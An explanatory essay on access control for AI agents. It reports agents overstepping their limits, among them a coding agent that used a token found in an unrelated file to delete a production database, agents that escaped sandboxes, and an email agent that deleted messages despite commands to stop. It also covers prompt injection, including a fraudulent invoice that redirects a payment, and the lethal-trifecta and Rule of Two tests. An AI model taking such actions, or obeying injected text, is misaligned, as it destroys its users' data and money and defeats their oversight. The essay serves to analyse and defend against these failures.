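# Harm from the access given to current AI systems, and how to reason about access control for AI

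## What it means to give an AI system access

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which resources a person or program may reach, what they may do there, and under what conditions. Operating systems and databases have enforced such rules for decades. The rules now also have to cover AI systems that read mail, run code, change databases and spend money on someone's behalf. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, the company would have refused outright a year earlier to give its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services. By the time of the post, such access was routine. Judging whether it leads to real harm and deciding what access to grant both depend on a few distinctions that the everyday word "access" obscures.

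The current systems in late November 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), and Google's Gemini Neon. The blogger thezvi discusses them together in *AI #196*. On how long such systems can work unattended, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished on their own 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, estimates that they complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, even after adjusting OpenAI's figures upward.

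### How text becomes action

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop and lets it call tools to pursue a goal. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent then calls tools to search the user's email, retrieve messages and write to local storage.

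In a hypothetical example, a small firm uses an agent as its accounts assistant. The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to the firm's orders in a database, and prepares a payment in the bank's online system. The owner reviews the prepared payments and releases them.

Each morning the surrounding software sends the model a block of text containing standing instructions, the task, and a description of every available tool. One tool searches and opens mail, one queries the database, and one prepares a payment. The model responds with either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in the details. If it is a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model gives an ordinary reply. One invoice might take four turns, in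 which the model requests a search of the mailbox, then the full text of a message, then the matching order, and then a payment of £1,840 to the supplier's account.

Text becomes action when the software executes the tool call. Until then, the request to pay £1,840 is only text, which the software can discard. To execute the request, the software presents a credential, such as a password or a digital token, and the bank acts on that credential. The bank cannot tell from the request whether a person or a model wrote it. The model does not need to hold the credential. In the original design of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, credentials stayed in the computer's keychain and never entered the virtual machine where the agent ran, so a misled agent had no credentials to disclose.

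That step can be hard to find when a model works a screen directly, through clicks and keystrokes, because the line between "decision" and "action" blurs, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. A rule can refer to a tool called "prepare payment" because its meaning is plain. But a click at a given spot on a web page may confirm a payment or just turn to the next page, and a rule written about clicks would treat both the same way.

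Ordinary accounting software also reads invoices and prepares payments, but a programmer fixed its steps in advance, so its code shows what access it needs. An agent receives a goal and chooses its steps as results come in. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that two paths to the same goal may therefore access different records, call different services and disclose different things, and that permission for one path need not cover the other. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them on the firm's machines or send them to a hosted service. The report may be the same either way, but in the second case the hosted service has received the records, so a finished task doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its permissions.

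### Capability, permission, authority, approval and disposition

Suppose the model behind the accounts assistant can write SQL, the language programs use to query and change databases. Suppose also that the database lets the assistant read one table, the list of orders, and that the model tends to ask before it deletes anything.

The skill with SQL is a capability, something the system can do if nothing stops it. A model that can write a query to look up an order can usually also write a command that empties the table. Capability is uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard of the research institute Epoch AI on the institute's own work tasks, although two of them lead its general index of capability. The evaluation organisation METR found a similar unevenness. According to Newsroom America's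 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models keep improving on tasks where a computer can check the result and remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR's tasks concerned AI research, not bookkeeping, but if the pattern carries over, we should expect an assistant to be better at writing a working deletion command than at telling whether the records should be deleted.

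The right to read the list of orders is a permission, which is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource. The database enforces this rule whatever the model writes, so even a valid deletion command returns an error. Anthropic remarks that a firm can therefore deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the live system. A permission is also different from a tool. The assistant's query tool passes on any SQL command, so the model can request a deletion without having permission to carry it out. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it is authorized to do.

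Authority is harder to determine from a settings page. Zhou and Zhang define it as the scope of resources that a party may access and the effects it may produce. The potential for harm depends on everything the system can actually read or change with all its permissions combined, which can be more than anyone intended. The assistant is allowed to read mail from suppliers and prepare payments. If it takes the account number for a payment from the invoice, these permissions together give anyone who can email the firm some influence over where the money goes, which neither permission does alone.

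An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a particular sensitive operation, such as the owner releasing a prepared payment. If the model asks whether it may delete an old order and the owner types "yes", that is also an approval, but the database will still block the deletion because its rule allows only reading. Approvals extend what an agent can do only where someone has built the software so that a "yes" permits the operation. An approval can also become outdated before it is carried out. Zhou and Zhang mention messages that wait in a queue while the contact changes or the approver has second thoughts. The same problem arises if a payment is approved on Monday and the supplier closes the receiving account on Tuesday.

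The model's tendency to ask before deleting is a disposition, meaning what a model tends to do in a given situation, whatever it says about itself. Developers instil dispositions through training and instructions. Dispositions can be strong, but they don't constrain a model in the way permissions do. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs it meets and the surrounding context. While the assistant's database account is read-only, whether the model asks first hardly affects the safety of the table. If the account gains the right to delete, the habit of asking becomes the only thing that protects the records, unless someone has added a check elsewhere.

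### Three routes to harm

The simplest way for an AI system to cause harm is through granted access, meaning access given to it, deliberately or carelessly, by someone entitled to do so. This can happen without anyone breaking in or any barrier failing. For example, an AI assistant might mistake a credit note for an invoice and prepare a payment that the firm does not owe. Or an administrator in a hurry might give the assistant's database account full rights over every table, and the assistant might later delete orders that it mistook for duplicates. The administrator never meant it to delete anything, but the loss still falls under granted access because he was entitled to give the assistant those rights.

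An outsider may also use the system's access, usually through prompt injection, in which the model reads the outsider's text as data but follows it as an instruction. A message that looks like an ordinary invoice could contain a line telling the assistant to prepare the payment to a different account, and the sender would need no login at the bank. An assistant that obeyed would be what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. A firm cannot simply forbid an agent to take direction from what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent must let a tool's documentation shape its behaviour in order to use the tool. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

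Obtained access is access that a system gains by its own actions, without being given it by anyone entitled to do so. For example, while the owner is on holiday and a supplier is pressing for money, the assistant finds the owner's bank login in an old message and uses it to release the payment. The firm had given the assistant access to the mailbox, but not the power to release payments. A model doesn't have to be hostile to do this. Anthropic describes Claude models that, to complete a task, escaped a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which code runs without reaching the rest of the machine or the network.

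Anthropic sorts the risks differently, into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. This scheme classifies risks by who starts the trouble, which helps in deciding what to monitor. But it doesn't separate models that misbehave within their permissions from models that go beyond them, and that distinction matters when deciding what access to grant. Narrower permissions limit the damage a model can do within them, but stopping a model that tries to get around them depends on how well they are enforced. A single incident can also combine the routes, as when an outsider's email causes the assistant to search for the owner's login.

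### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. It calls the second part the blast radius, meaning the most damage a system could do with the authority it has. Anthropic claims that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius grows as models become more capable and people give them more access.

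The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose the accounts assistant prepares 500 payments a month, one in a thousand goes to the wrong account without the owner noticing, and each such error costs £2,000. The expected loss is 500 × 0.001 × £2,000, or £1,000 a month. Suppose a new model then errs only once in ten thousand payments, so the owner lets the assistant handle the large contracts as well and stops checking. An error now costs £50,000 on average. The expected loss rises to 500 × 0.0001 × £50,000, or £2,500 a month, even though the model is ten times as reliable. The figures are made up, but they show how both halves of Anthropic's claim can be true whether the expected loss rises or falls.

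Multiplying the likelihood of failure by the blast radius gives an upper limit on the expected loss rather than an estimate, because most failures do far less than the worst possible damage. Estimating the loss means multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it would do, then adding up the results. The probability also depends on whether someone is trying to cause the failure. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time. That may be tolerable against accidents, but an attacker can look for the 1% of forbidden requests that get through and keep using them.

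The likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do are not independent. Anthropic concedes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A more capable model can therefore make some kinds of failure more likely. Wider access can increase the likelihood as well as the damage, because an assistant can only be fooled by a fraudulent email if it reads email. The claim that likelihood has fallen steadily comes from a company that sells agents, and its post supports the claim mainly with failure rates for its current defences, not with measurements over time. The claim about damage needs less support, since a system with more authority could do more harm almost by definition. Anthropic has also acted on that claim to its own disadvantage, holding back a model, Claude Mythos Preview,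 in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high.

It proposes limiting a growing blast radius through containment, which it uses to mean limits on what a system can affect, enforced by software or hardware outside the model. A related and much older approach is least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions needed for the current task.

### What "real risk" can mean

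People who disagree about whether AI agents pose a real risk are often counting different things. Some count damage that has already happened, such as when a firm has paid a fraudster or its orders are gone. This is the strongest evidence, but it takes the longest to arrive. It is also incomplete, because harm through permitted access can leave little trace. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned document has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

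Others count near misses, in which something went wrong but a barrier, a person or luck prevented the loss. If the owner spots a strange account number on a prepared payment and cancels it, the firm loses nothing but learns that its assistant can be fooled. Failures in tests also count as near misses, though a test may include temptations or attacks that the assistant would seldom meet in the firm's own mailbox.

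Expected loss, the sum from the payments example, is a forecast. A firm would need it to decide whether to grant a permission, but it is the hardest of these quantities to get. Calculating it requires a failure rate, which in turn requires a count of all the tasks that went well, and incident reports seldom include one. A firm may also go a year without an incident while its assistant has permission to empty every table in the database. For this reason, Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did.

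## Harm done with access that was granted

Deletions are the clearest losses caused through granted access, because owners soon notice what is missing and logs record which credential sent the command. One of the best documented happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates it to 24 April 2026.

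### Deleted data

PocketOS had given a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, on the live system as well as the test copy. Within nine seconds, a single request deleted the live production database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

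The next morning people turned up to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The lasting loss was small, but Crane could not have known that while rebuilding the bookings.

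A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full control. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment. He conceded that the broadest scope was the easiest to choose when creating a token. A token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from the live database. But Railway's limits don't restrict what a token can do within its environment, and the job needed a token that could only change web domains. Railway has since started delaying deletions requested by a program for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions from its website. That delay would have helped whatever the token's scope.

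One could also class this case as obtained access, since the agent went looking for a token that nobody had given it for this purpose. The accounts assistant that finds its owner's bank login does much the same, but in that example the firm had deliberately reserved the release of payments for the owner. PocketOS had left a powerful token within the agent's reach, with only written instructions against destructive commands, which is closer to giving access through carelessness. A similar failure had occurred in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database.

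In a milder case in December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people, writes that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, according to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, but Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

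Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and not AI, but it did not deny that Kiro made the change. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A role without the right to delete the environment would have prevented the outage, and a compulsory second review, which Amazon has since introduced for production access, might have prevented it too. OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* reproduces a quotation in which a senior AWS employee spoke of at least two such outages, but Amazon calls the report of a second one entirely false.

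In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that people can link to their own accounts. She told it to confirm before acting, but then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox, as she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete the emails despite her commands to stop. It is unclear how many she recovered.

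Yue suspected that the size of the inbox caused the problem, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When a session's text grows too long for the model, the software compresses the older part, a step called context compaction. In Çıtak's account, the instruction to ask first disappeared in that step. The instruction was part of the same text as the emails, so the software could remove it. If the mail account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, the mail service would have enforced the limit regardless of compaction.

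### A permission wider than its owner meant

An agent can also do harm without breaking a rule or losing an instruction. Meta's Muse is a personal assistant that browses, negotiates and sends messages for its user. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, let it answer people interested in a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. When Muse asked whether to allow its messages once or permanently, he chose "Allow Always", according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Robb had also entered his address himself as the pickup location in the message template. He expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer.

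Muse agreed a price with a buyer, sent him Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the times from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm, received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27 and left at 9:38. He then gave Robb a negative rating. Robb did not learn of the visit until later that night.

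It is unclear what price Muse accepted. Mint reports $600 but also mentions an error in how the price appeared, and the screenshots show the keyboard listed at CA$15. Robb complained of a lowball offer, and $600 would not have been low for that listing, so the higher figure is probably wrong. Whatever the price, the main harm was that a stranger received Robb's home address and made a wasted trip. The two men later cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else, but the disclosure of the address can't be undone.

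Meta found no breach of its privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly. If that finding is right, Muse did only what its software allowed. The permission covered one kind of operation, sending messages, but a message can answer a question, disclose an address or conclude a sale. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes this as a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action. Separate permissions for accepting an offer and for sending the address would have closed that gap, but they would also have caused more interruptions, which people hope to avoid by choosing "always".

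### Advice that an employee followed

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta contributed to a security incident without touching the exposed data itself. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, unauthorised employees had access to sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. The database lists Meta's internal severity grade as SEV1. Meta confirmed the incident and said no user data was mishandled.

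The agent needed permission to read the question and post a reply. It did not need permission to change who could see the data, because the employee made that change. Taking away the agent's right to post would have stopped the unapproved reply, but the exposure might have happened anyway, because the engineer could have read the same advice, found it sensible and posted it in the forum. A more dependable safeguard would have limited the employee, for example by requiring a second person to confirm any change that opens sensitive data to more people.

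The agent's permissions did not allow it to cause the exposure, so on a strict reading the exposure lay outside its authority. But a firm that examined only those permissions would miss this route to damage. To the extent that readers act on the agent's advice without checking it, the agent can influence anything they can change, and no setting on the agent controls how often they check.

Amazon had a similar incident at about the same time, during a run of outages on its retail site. Amazon says that in one of them an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the outages involved code written by AI. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. If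 Amazon's account is right, a colleague who trusted the same wiki page could have given the same bad advice, so the incident is weak evidence of a danger specific to AI. However, a tool that answers every engineer's questions can spread outdated information much further than one colleague could.

### How common such harm is

These cases became public partly because of who was affected, since an office worker who loses 200 emails to an agent seldom makes the news. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Yue works on AI safety at Meta, and Robb reviews technology for an audience.

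Less prominent reports suggest that such failures have occurred across products and years. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer left it unusable. The AI Incident Database lists a report that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files on a startup founder's Mac. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's built-in agent deleted a disk holding backups of a production database after he had asked it to analyse a connection error. That last report is unverified, but if accurate, an agent designed for the platform made much the same mistake as the outside agent at PocketOS.

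METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more systematic count, covering 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that supplied them anonymously. Of the public ones, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and most of the cheating in its own tests, where it found more than 100 dishonest solutions and kept only the most interesting.

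This rule does not select for damage, because METR (2026) grades overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended. An agent that cheats harmlessly on a test can therefore qualify, while one that destroys a database through an honest misunderstanding may not. The examples of overreach include breaking out of sandboxes and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have, and in both the agent obtained access rather than being granted it. None of the public sources behind the 44 covers the cases described above, although Meta took part in METR's exercise and could have supplied one of the anonymous incidents.

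The count is also incomplete, as METR acknowledges. It relies mostly on public reporting, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to notice. METR assembled the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. Each company could redact non-public information about itself or withdraw without any announcement.

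Other collections are weaker. 15 Research Lab's *15RL Incident Report* (2026) counts 214 incidents over six months, a third of them unauthorised file access, but it combines public disclosures with red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a system fail. It also covers only agents that lacked adequate controls on their actions, so it cannot show how much such controls help. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* repeats a claim by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that incidents rose fivefold in six months. A fivefold increase in the use of agents over that period would produce the same rise even if agents failed at the same rate. Globaia's *Already Happening*, a selection of AI harms, attributes the growth in recorded incidents to both wider deployment and better reporting.

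Surveys by security vendors and industry groups can also be biased, because the organisation running the survey often sells a solution and firms that have had trouble have more reason to answer. An "incident" can mean anything from a blocked request to a lost database. Even without these problems, a survey usually measures the share of firms with at least one incident, which depends heavily on how much they use their agents. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing seriously on each task, and every firm runs 100,000 tasks a year. A firm's chance of a year without a serious failure is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of firms would truthfully report an incident. If each firm ran only 10,000 tasks with the same agent, about 10% would.

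None of these counts includes the number of tasks attempted, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They can show only that a kind of failure occurs and give a minimum number of cases. Download figures can't replace the missing number. Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian, gives 3 million downloads for Muse, but dividing Robb's one mishap by that number would be meaningless, because a download is not a Marketplace sale and most botched sales go unreported. Percentages within a collection aren't failure rates either. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of its 44 incidents, but that proportion depends on which incidents METR chose to include.

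A firm that logs its own agents' work knows how many tasks they attempted, so it can estimate how often they fail. If 3,000 similar tasks pass without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, because at that rate a clean run of 3,000 would happen only about 5% of the time. The estimate holds only if the firm would have noticed a failure and if future tasks resemble past ones. Such a record also doesn't rule out rare disasters. An agent that destroys a database once in 10,000 tasks would complete 3,000 tasks without doing so about three times out of four.

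### Are these ordinary mistakes?

In Amazon's case, a role had the wrong permissions, and the company told the Financial Times that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This is the core of the sceptic's argument, and it extends easily to the other cases. Railway's system treated the request at PocketOS as it would have treated one from an ordinary script with the same token. Yue gave a program the power to delete her mail, and Robb pressed a button marked "Allow Always". People also make such mistakes without AI. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a software company, deleted its live database by hand, and several of the company's backup methods turned out not to work.

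The sceptic can add that the damage was modest and mostly reversible. PocketOS got its data back. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* contrasts the AWS interruption with a much larger outage that October, which took down Alexa, Fortnite and ChatGPT for hours. Administrators also knew about narrow tokens, delayed deletion and second reviewers long before language models were given access to systems. On this view, the incidents call for better administration, and focusing on the AI distracts from that.

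The sceptic is largely right about the remedies but overlooks what an agent can do with permissions its task does not need. A script with Crane's token could have changed web domains for years without endangering the database, because its code contained no other operation. An agent's actions are not fixed by code in this way, so giving it the same token creates a new risk even though nobody has changed a setting.

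People improvise too, but they usually know things that the permissions leave out. A human assistant answering Robb's buyers would have been unlikely to tell one that Robb was at home without checking. Abdelwahab argues that people understand the difference between "production" and "staging" even where a system treats them alike, and that they stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on. He offers no measurements, and Railway has an interest in drawing attention away from its tokens. His account of Railway's own safeguards is stronger evidence, because the 48-hour delay applied to deletions on the website, where people click, but not to the route the agent used. Safeguards designed around human habits may not apply when an agent does the same job another way.

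Instructions are also less dependable with agents than with employees. Employees sometimes disregard instructions, but an agent can also lose them. Yue had told her agent to confirm before acting, and it lost that instruction because her inbox was too large. Crane's agent had rules against destructive commands, and when he asked it about the deletion afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a model can produce a plausible explanation even if it is false, so the text is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. It does suggest that the rules were available to the model and did not stop it.

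Only some kinds of harm are reversible. A provider can restore a database if a copy survives, and PocketOS was lucky that one did, since Crane believed the recent backups were gone. But when a home address has been exposed, or the wrong employees have seen private data, the exposure can't be undone.

These cases support the sceptic's claims that faulty permissions were usually a cause and that ordinary controls would have prevented most of the damage. They don't show that an agent is no riskier than an employee or a script with the same access. People make such mistakes too, but comparing how often would require failure rates for people and agents doing the same work with the same permissions, and the public counts don't include either rate.

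## Harm done by outsiders through an AI system's access

The losses at PocketOS and Amazon were accidental, but someone who wants to cause a loss may not need a login if he can make a program that has one act for him. Security engineers knew about this problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a case from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, and called it "a nearly true story".

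### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler should put debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file in a system directory. Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could update the statistics, but the directory also held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the file for his debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

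Hardy considered the obvious repairs and ruled them out. The compiler could reject any output file in the system directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to put output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

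The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's own solution was to replace file names with references, which he calls "capabilities", that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user then can't direct the compiler to the billing file just by typing its name, because he has to hand over a reference that he already holds.

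### Why an agent that reads mail is a confused deputy

The accounts assistant also uses the firm's authority while working with text from other people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which an agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content. The paper notes that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions.

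An outsider can misuse the assistant in more ways than a user could misuse the compiler. The compiler's code fixed what it would do with a user's text, so the user could choose only where the output went, but an agent may respond to an email with any tool call it can make. The programmer Simon Willison explains why in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The owner's instructions and the supplier's email end up in one sequence of text, and Willison writes that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. He coined the term "prompt injection" for this problem, after SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Nobody has yet found an equally dependable way to separate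 instructions from outside text for a language model.

Suppose a fraudster sends the assistant an invoice with an instruction to use a different bank account. If the model follows it, the software presents the firm's credential as usual, and the bank accepts the request because the assistant is allowed to prepare payments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states more generally that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions someone has authorised. The owner must still release the payment, and the fraud succeeds if he does so without noticing the changed account number.

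The assistant still has to read the invoice, so the firm needs a rule about what an email may influence. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps to settle a choice from information with the authority to change what is allowed. In their example, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the approved recipient of a report, while a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task, but nobody has approved sending the report to Bob. In the same way, the assistant can use an invoice to identify the order it concerns, but only someone at the firm should be able to change a supplier's account number.

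Restricting the form of an outsider's answer doesn't solve this. Zhou and Zhang imagine a source that may reply only "yes" or "no" when the agent asks whether a confidential draft is approved for release. A "yes" from the wrong source is enough to make the agent send the draft out.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent is open to data theft if it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to plant an instruction that makes the agent collect the data and send it to him. Removing any of the three prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the instruction.

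People often create the combination without noticing, by connecting tools from different suppliers to one agent. A single tool can also provide all of it. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that could read reports filed by any stranger, open private code, and publish changes. His 2025 post lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way the data got out, but the models could still be manipulated.

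New security holes have continued to appear. In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had got Claude's chat product to disclose a user's name, home city and employer to a website. Anthropic had already limited which web addresses Claude could open to prevent such leaks, and it closed the gap that Paul used. Paul's result and those on Willison's list are demonstrations, so they belong with the near misses. They prove that such attacks work on products people use, but not how often criminals carry them out. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, though he expected something expensive to happen.

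The accounts assistant clearly has the first two parts of the trifecta, because it reads the firm's orders and strangers' emails. It has no tool for sending mail, and its only way to reach an outsider is the reference line on a payment, which the owner sees before releasing the payment. By this test, the assistant is probably fairly safe from data theft. But no private data has to leave the firm for the fraudster to get the money he wants, or for the assistant to follow an instruction to delete orders.

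### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison acknowledged that limit in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and welcomed a broader test from Meta, published two days earlier. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

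"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties should not work without a person's approval or another reliable check.

The assistant has all three properties, so under Meta's rule the owner has to keep releasing the payments himself unless he removes one. He could let the assistant read mail only from known suppliers, although mail from a fraudster who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. He could take away its access to the orders and the bank, which would leave it little to do. Or he could let it read and match invoices without preparing payments. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has partway through its work, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

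The rule treats A and C together as acceptable, which is sometimes a mistake. Suppose the firm has a second agent that reads messages from the public and updates the notices on the firm's website, but has no access to confidential data. A stranger's message could still lead it to announce that the firm has gone out of business. Soon after praising the rule, Willison added a similar objection to his post. He wrote that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data, and regretted that an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity.

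A defender of the rule could reply that the website is a "sensitive system", which would give the second agent all three properties. But B would then have to cover anything whose alteration would hurt someone. Almost every agent that can change something important would have B as well as C, so in practice the rule would bar such agents from reading strangers' text without supervision. This is stricter than Meta's wording, but probably the better rule.

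Neither test covers an agent that fails without an outsider's involvement. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion mentions no hostile text, and a coding agent that reads only its own company's files satisfies the Rule of Two because it has only properties B and C. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not address, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

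### How often attacks succeed

Both tests assume that a determined attacker can eventually fool the model. Vendors have made that harder. Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, measures how easily attackers can get a model to follow injected instructions. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time.

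If each attack on an AI system succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, that chance is 9.5% for 100 attacks and 63% for 1,000. Sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing, so a firm that someone has singled out can face a high risk even when each message is very unlikely to succeed.

The measured 5–6% is well below 9.5%, but rounding could account for the whole difference. A true rate of 0.055% would appear as 0.1% and give 5.4% over 100 independent attempts. A better reason to distrust the formula is that attempts on the same target have a lot in common. If the assistant's instructions make it immune to a certain trick, the hundredth version of that trick will probably fail too.

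Suppose that 93% of the situations in a test are completely safe, and that in the other 7% each attempt has a 1 in 70 chance of succeeding. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. But attackers succeed in only 5.3% of situations after 100 attempts and 7% after 1,000, compared with 63% after 1,000 if every situation had the same 0.1% chance. The average is a poor guide to any one firm's risk, because a firm in the safe group could receive fraudulent emails for years without loss, while one in the vulnerable group would have about a three in four chance of a successful attack within 100 attempts.

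The formula is not even a reliable upper limit, because other kinds of dependence help the attacker. He can learn from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. A text that works on one copy of a model will also often work on others, so a fraudster who finds such a text can send it to every firm that uses the same assistant.

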